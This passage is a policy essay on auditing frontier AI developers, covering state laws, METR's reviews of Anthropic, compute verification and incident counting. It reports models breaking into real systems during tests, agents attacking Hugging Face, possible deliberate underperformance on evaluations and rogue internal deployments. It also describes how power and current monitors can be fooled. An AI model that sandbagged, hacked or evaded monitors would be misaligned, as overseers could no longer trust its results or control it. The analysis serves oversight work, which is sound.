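This is mostly a compliance audit, since the act, like California's, sets no minimum standard for the framework. But the auditor must check compliance with all of section 10, which also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who took this prohibition seriously would have to test whether the developer's public claims about its models were true, which comes close to a substantive audit. A more cautious auditor could check that the required documents existed and say little about their accuracy. The duty to report safety incidents is in a different section, so the audit need not cover it.

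The state may learn no more than the public. The developer sends the Attorney General and the state's emergency agency a redacted copy of the audit report, and may still redact the report if they ask for access to it. Yet the act exempts *unredacted* audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some. Officials might obtain them in a lawsuit.

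A developer that skips the audit faces the same capped fines as one that makes a false statement. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report, though fraud laws might apply. It does not create a body to license or inspect auditors, and it has no clear rule against an auditor selling consulting services to the developer it audits. Sarbanes-Oxley restricts such services for auditors of company accounts.

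Even so, these audits could matter beyond Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the California, New York and Illinois laws to work as a national standard, because developers operate their models across the country.

### Auditors in Gujarat

An auditor's fee can't depend on its findings, but a developer that dislikes them can hire a different auditor the following year. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how much this kind of dependence on the client matters.

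Gujarat required many industrial plants to commission regular pollution audits. Each plant chose and paid an auditor approved by the state's pollution board. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the board, that changed these arrangements for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, and left the rest under the existing system.

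For the first group, the experimenters assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams returned to some plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but repeat measurements indicated that 59% did. Auditors often reported readings just under the limit. Even if all the violations they reported were real, 52 of every 93 plants they cleared, or 56%, were over the limit. A clean audit therefore lowered the chance that a plant was over the limit by at most three percentage points, from 59% to 56%.

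Auditors working under the new arrangements were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from finding more honest people.

The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which were most likely to face a serious penalty from the regulator. Accurate audits probably changed what plants did because a bad result could lead to a penalty.

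The experiment changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work at once, so it does not show how much each change contributed. A famous frontier developer may also fear a scandal more than a Gujarati factory does, and a large audit firm has a reputation to protect. Particulates have a legal limit and an agreed method of measurement, whereas two teams assessing a model's dangerous capabilities might disagree for good reasons. The comparison works best for factual claims, such as how many times a developer ran a test.

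Illinois could copy much of the design without a new source of money. SB 315 already charges large developers a share of the act's administrative costs. The state could collect auditors' fees from developers in the same way, assign the auditors itself, and pay a second team to repeat part of each audit.

### How much an auditor can rule out

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion on very different evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

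| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly concerns particular systems and relies heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a fuller look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
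| AAL-3 | Takes fewer of the company's assumptions for granted and examines its systems and procedures more fully | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels describe how strong the evidence is, not how safe the developer is. An AAL-2 audit could show quite convincingly that a company's safeguards were poor. If nobody can yet carry out an AAL-4 audit, a determined developer could still deceive the best auditors available, for instance by keeping test results on a system the auditors didn't know about.

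Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests, so an audit confined to released products could have missed the conditions that made the attack possible. Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors list the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse when one of them stops being true. A finding about one version of a model might lapse within days, while one about the company's management could last longer.

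Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems or insure against their failures, so they may gain from wider auditing. But the proposal would also restrict auditors. It calls for waiting periods for people moving between developers and audit firms, and for a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 is probably the best public example of an outside body examining a developer's argument about risk. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic divided its argument about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, into eight claims. It argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment was unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm.

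Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this case for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' still limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

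METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic matters because developers keep making models more capable. If a model is safe mainly because it could not do much damage, its successor may not be safe with the same safeguards. A headline that reported only the agreement would leave out the reason for it.

The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, and these also led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have had too much confidence in the monitoring, and could not have known this without METR.

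#### A speed-up of almost two

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the danger that AI would speed up the development of more powerful AI. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

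The disagreement seems to have been partly about one number. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

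Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, and an auditor looking only for false statements might have passed it. But a reader wondering how close the company was to a danger threshold would want to know that the estimate was almost exactly at the threshold, and that the company was unsure which side it was on.

#### Who controls the published review

Anthropic had different powers over each of METR's three autumn publications:

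| Subject | What METR used | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | Mainly company data, a questionnaire and an interview, with a few tests of its own | Could review and edit it |
| Misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal report only | Could veto or redact it, but did neither |
| Automated research, November | The private report and extensive other non-public data | Could redact non-public information |

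The greater access in November came with limits on what METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the second review, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing details that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least knew that some evidence was missing.

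That evidence could also be interpreted in more than one way, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to weigh it. Outsiders who might have interpreted it differently had no chance to do so.

#### Evaluators inside the company

The November assessment came after Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, a change it announced in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, and named SecureBio and Accenture as others it was working with. It had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

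In September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised this access, Gyges (2026) had already argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

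The point about authority is hard to answer. A bank can't dismiss its government supervisor, while Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. METR's published criticism is some evidence that it is not simply protecting Anthropic, and it did the Mythos 5.1 evaluation without payment. But METR concluded in its May, October and November reviews that the risk was low. Those findings are consistent with the risk really being low, and also with friendly evaluators giving Anthropic the benefit of the doubt on close questions. The Gujarat experiment suggests having a second team with no ties to either organisation repeat part of the work to find out which explanation is right.

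### Government testing and the federal bills

Governments can also test models themselves before release. Officials do not depend on a developer for their income, and some can see classified information about weapons that a private auditor could not. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. That same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July.

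A month may be long enough to test whether a model can help with a cyberattack, but it is a short time to learn how a company monitors its agents or handles warnings from staff. Secrecy also limits what others can conclude. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The public doesn't know which tests officials ran or what would have counted as a failure, so it has to take the government's word instead of the developer's.

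Members of Congress have proposed giving government evaluation a stronger legal basis. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three main proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
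- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

Government evaluators inside a company would answer much of Gyges's objection, because the company could not send them away. Under an approval requirement, regulators would also check models before they cause harm. But the requirement would make officials responsible for delays, and a regulator with too few experts might approve models based on the developers' own documents.

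None of the three would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audits could continue. A draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress might have overridden such laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz did not find it clearly better than passing nothing, because it would displace so much state law. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

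A developer could satisfy Illinois's SB 315 by complying with a federal law that the state had designated as equivalent, but only if that law also required independent third-party audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting. It is unclear whether evaluation by federal officials would count.

#### Licensed private verifiers

Congress could instead license private verifiers and require developers to hire one. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a version of this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). The government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum level of risk, and the verifiers would compete to find good ways of achieving them. The government could withdraw the licence of a verifier that failed to achieve those results.

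Licensing private verifiers would let the state draw on expertise it can't easily hire, and the verifiers would risk losing their licence, not just a single client. But if developers chose among the licensed firms, those firms might still compete to be lenient. Gujarat's auditors needed the pollution board's approval and still reported false readings. Licensing would work better if the government also assigned the verifiers and re-checked some of their work.

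### Practical objections

Few people can audit a frontier developer, and many of them have worked for one. A similar shortage helped to stop the Pentagon's cybersecurity assessments, but the Pentagon needed to assess more than 100,000 companies, while only about a dozen have published frontier safety frameworks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a single pilot exercise that included four of the largest, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit firms could also combine their specialists.

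The small number of developers makes auditors' independence harder to protect. An auditor with five clients that pay equal fees would lose a fifth of its income if one of them left. Paying auditors centrally would help more in this market than in one with thousands of clients.

Developers also worry that auditors will leak their secrets. Each person with access to model weights or unreleased research is another person a thief could target. SB 315 lets a developer keep documents on its premises and restrict copying, and auditors can answer many questions without the weights. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems. But an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare a log seen on Monday with an interview on Thursday. Letting auditors take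 notes that stay in the building would protect the secrets while hindering the audit less.

An audit can turn into box-ticking if the auditor checks only what is easiest to count. For example, if a framework requires a risk assessment before each release, the auditor might confirm that a file called "risk assessment" exists without asking whether it is any good. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures and change the scope as problems emerge. But too much freedom would make results hard to compare across developers. It might be best to combine a fixed list of checks with some that the auditor chooses and does not announce beforehand, so that developers can prepare for only part of the audit.

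Even a careful audit can give false comfort to people who misunderstand what it covered. SB 315 requires an audit of the developer's compliance, although DLA Piper (2026) describes it as requiring "third-party audits of artificial intelligence (AI) models". A compliant developer can still release a dangerous model. Stating the scope and assurance level at the top of each report would help careful readers, but it would do less for people who see only that a company passed.

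How much a clean report should reassure readers depends on how often auditors miss problems. If 40% of developers had a serious breach and auditors found 80% of the breaches, a developer with a clean report would still have about a 12% chance of being in breach. If auditors found only 10%, the chance would be almost 38%, so readers would learn very little from the audit. Nobody knows how often AI auditors miss breaches. Brundage and colleagues recommend a body to oversee auditors, like the one that inspects auditors of American companies' accounts. Such a body could estimate the miss rate by having a different team repeat a random sample of audits.

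## Which AI safety claims need checking

Qualified auditors are scarce, so they should spend their time on the claims where a check makes the most difference. Five questions help identify those claims.

1. Can outsiders observe whether the claim is true? If they can, they will catch most errors without an auditor.
2. Does the declarant know? A penalty deters lying, but it does much less about a fault that nobody in the company has noticed.
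3. What does the declarant gain from error? A larger gain calls for a larger penalty or a higher detection probability.
4. Can anyone undo the harm once the truth emerges? If not, the check has to come before people rely on the claim.
5. What does a check cost?

Companies can be wrong about the second question. Anthropic disclosed that it had missed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

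For the fifth, METR's autumn study of research speed at Anthropic gives an idea of the upper end. It took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Suppose a check on that scale costs $500,000, the claim has a 5% chance of being seriously wrong, and the check would reveal the error half the time. The check pays for itself if an undetected serious error would do at least $20 million of harm on average. That would be true if one such error in 50 led to a $1 billion catastrophe.

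| Claim | Can outsiders see? | Does the developer know? | Gain from error | Can harm be undone? | Cost of a check | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A framework or report is public | Yes | Yes | Small | Mostly | Minutes | Face value |
| Computing power used in training | Partly | Roughly | Large near a legal threshold | Mostly | Low, if a cloud provider has records | Face value with a penalty |
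| Dangerous-capability test results | Partly, after release | The score, perhaps not the ability | Large near a risk threshold | Often not | Days or weeks | Spot checks |
| Security of model weights | No | Partly | Savings on security | No | Weeks | Full audit |
| Number and severity of incidents | Only if a victim notices | Partly | Reputation, fewer investigations | Sometimes | Moderate, with good logs | Spot checks |
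| Safeguards on internal models | No | Often not | Faster research | Perhaps not | Months | Full audit |

### Publication and computing power

Anyone can look up whether a developer has published a framework, so checking this claim doesn't require an inspector. The law still needs a penalty for failing to publish, because many sponsors of drug trials missed reporting deadlines even though the public could see that they had.

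Computing power matters because the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain had no independent technical means of verifying the figures developers report. A developer can calculate its figure by multiplying four numbers:

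operations = chips × seconds × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation

Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that the training actually achieves, is the hardest of the four to determine. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on two language models, estimates 4.6 × 10^23 operations for the larger one, about 2.2 times what the developer would have got by assuming 30% utilisation throughout. Both totals are far below the EU threshold, but a developer that honestly declared 6 × 10^24 on the 30% assumption could be over it by the other method.

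A penalty suits this claim because the developer knows how many chips it used and for how long, and a cloud provider often has billing records to check against the declaration. Ansari rates these records as usable now, though they don't cover a developer's own data centres or total its use across several providers. A regulator could reserve spot checks for declarations within a factor of about three of a threshold.

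Electricity use offers evidence of AI training that does not depend on the developer's paperwork. Training repeats the same step, so a data centre's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used simulated data to test a method of finding that rhythm. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. An operator who varied the work in each step could hide training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale training, this disguise required 93% to 267% more computing power.

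*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a monitor that recorded the current a real chip drew during permitted work and then looked for departures from that pattern. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between bursts of inference (running a finished model), typically within three seconds. An operator could sabotage it by secretly training during the reference recordings. When Kimpson added 18 short stretches of training to the 340 reference stretches that set the alarm threshold, detection of one kind of hidden training fell to zero. A simple test would not have exposed the fault, because the monitor still detected ordinary training and raised no alarms on permitted work that might have warned the inspector. The experiment used one chip and a very small model.

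A verifier can also repeat part of the training. In *SciCheck* (2026), a scientist commits to a cryptographic record of each segment of a run, and someone else then re-runs a randomly chosen sample of the segments. If a tenth of the segments were invented, a sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 88% of the time. The method tests only the run that the scientist submitted. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records digests of all traffic into and out of a data centre, so that the operator can later show that its declared work accounts for the traffic. Similarly, the device can't reveal a data centre that nobody declared.

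Arms control specialists would want much more than a penalty, because no court can fine a rival government. The mechanisms they most need are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

Other specialists doubt that the true figure is very useful. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes four ways to build a highly capable model and stay under a training threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and letting a model compute for longer when it answers. It still accepts thresholds as a first screen for models that deserve a closer look, which seems the right use for them.

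### A test result, worked through

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards once a model answers 50% of a set of 200 biology questions correctly. The developer runs the test once and honestly reports a score of 42% in the system card.

With 200 questions, chance alone gives a margin of about seven points either way, so the model's long-run score could be anywhere from 35% to 49%. The choice of set-up can matter more. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, gave a small Llama model questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

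| Set-up | Score |
|---|---|
| Compressed model, three runs | 48.6%, 51.4% and 52.6% |
| The 51.4% run, leaving out answers the scoring program could not read | 57.4% |
| Uncompressed model | 58.9% |
| Published score, with five worked examples in the prompt | 66.7% |

A developer could honestly report any of these as the model's score. If the threshold were 60%, the model would cross it only in the last row.

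Even a precise test score can mislead. According to *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), any reassuring result assumes that the evaluators have thought of all the relevant routes to harm, that a model which fails the test cannot do the dangerous task, and that the evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability. The third assumption fails if, for example, safety training makes the model refuse biology questions that it could answer if someone stole and retrained it, or if the model recognises the test and underperforms. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its August risk report that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

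| Possible error | What an outside repeat would settle |
|---|---|
| Luck | Nearly everything, given enough runs |
| Faulty scoring or the wrong version of the model | Nearly everything, if the outsiders have the release version and the raw answers |
| Weak prompts or missing tools | A higher score exposes the error, but a second low score may mean that both teams missed the same technique |
| Deliberate underperformance | Little, since the model may do the same again |
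| A test that does not measure the danger | Nothing |
| A route to harm that nobody considered | Nothing |

If outsiders repeated the test with better prompts and consistently got 58%, they would show that the model had crossed the threshold, but not that anyone had lied. If they got 43%, they would have good evidence that the developer reported its result accurately, but much weaker evidence that the model was safe. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) makes a similar distinction. Behavioural tests can establish that a model has a capability, but a model that hides a property during testing produces the same test results as one that never had it.

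Secure hardware can remove some of the simpler errors. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, an isolated part of a processor runs the test and signs a record that ties the result to one model and one set of questions. The developer can keep its weights secret and the auditor its questions, and users can later confirm that the model they are using is the one that was tested. Everyone has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. The record does not show whether the test was any good, or how often the developer practised beforehand on other machines.

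The prototype was also slow. At its measured speed, a test that produced a million tokens (word fragments) would take about six days, compared with under an hour and a half on an ordinary graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expected secure graphics chips to help, but in 2025 these could not yet split one model across several chips, which frontier models require.

Spot checks are suitable for most test results. Outsiders can repeat a few tests without telling the developer in advance which ones, and repeat more when a score is close to a threshold. Barnett and Thiergart want a stricter approach, in which developers must justify every assumption to outside experts and regulators halt development if the justification falls short. This comes close to a full audit of each reassuring result. It makes sense for a model that might be near a dangerous threshold, but it would waste scarce experts'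 time on a model much weaker than those already in public use.

### Stolen weights and uncounted incidents

Nobody can recall stolen weights, and a thief has no reason to announce the theft. The developer knows which protections it has bought but may be wrong about whether they work. Between January and July 2026, Anthropic was wrong about a related protection, the isolation of its tests. A configuration error in an outside partner's test environment gave its models internet access during evaluations that were supposed to have none, and the models broke into real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to "a failure of operational security".

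The usual check on security is a penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in and, for example, copy a decoy file stored alongside the model weights. Success proves that a weakness exists, but failure shows only that one team found no way in during the weeks and by the methods its contract allowed. A foreign intelligence service might spend years trying and bribe an employee. A full audit would therefore also examine who has access to the weights and whether anyone noticed the testers. The auditor should publish its conclusion but not the details, because they would help thieves.

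A company can undercount incidents even when it searches for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company reported three break-ins on 30 July after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering files for an upcoming outside review by METR, staff found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. But the final stage of that search relied on Claude to judge 9.2 million flagged transcripts, so any incident that Claude misjudged could still be missing from the count.

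An inspector sampling transcripts at random would almost certainly have missed these incidents. If each incident occupied one transcript, a sample of 100,000 would have less than a 0.1% chance of including any of the four. Sampling is better for testing how a developer classifies the events it has already flagged. If an inspector draws 300 events that the developer dismissed as harmless and finds nothing serious, the share of serious ones is probably below 1%. That could still leave up to 92,000 serious events out of 9.2 million, so the inspector should draw most heavily from the worrying categories, such as contact with outside servers. Victims' reports can also reveal incidents missing from the log. For the few most serious incidents, the outside investigations that METR favours would come closer to a full audit.

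### Safeguards for models used inside the company

Outsiders can't see how a developer controls its internal models, and weak controls may let the developer do research faster. The four developers in METR's early-2026 pilot gave evaluators access to their most capable internal models and to private information about monitoring. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it hard to shut down. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that outside researchers later found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring. It adds that METR had not verified OpenAI's statement that it had fixed the gaps affecting its production safeguards.

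These findings justify a full audit, but an audit will not always give a clear answer. METR let companies leave the pilot silently, and it omitted some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions. Its later study at Anthropic measured the speed of research, not the quality of safeguards, and the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

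*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests re-running parts of the training and testing to confirm that a developer followed its *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Technical checks like this can help, but someone still has to judge whether the argument is good.

Specialists disagree about what that person should look at. AI control researchers try to design safeguards that would limit harm even from a hostile model, and an auditor can test these by attacking them. Seth and Sankarapu reply that such tests don't show whether the model *is* hostile, and they want evidence from inside it. They cite research in which probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if one response in 10,000 were deceptive,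 about 99% of the alarms would be false. The probes also require access to the model's internals, which independent verifiers seldom get.

An auditor can therefore check the claim "our safeguards would stop this model if it tried to escape" more thoroughly than "this model has no hidden goals". Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial of the internal methods. If others cannot reproduce the results, they suggest that governments ask developers to support narrower claims. Until that trial is done, a regulator would do better to ask for the claim about safeguards and have someone test it by attacking them.
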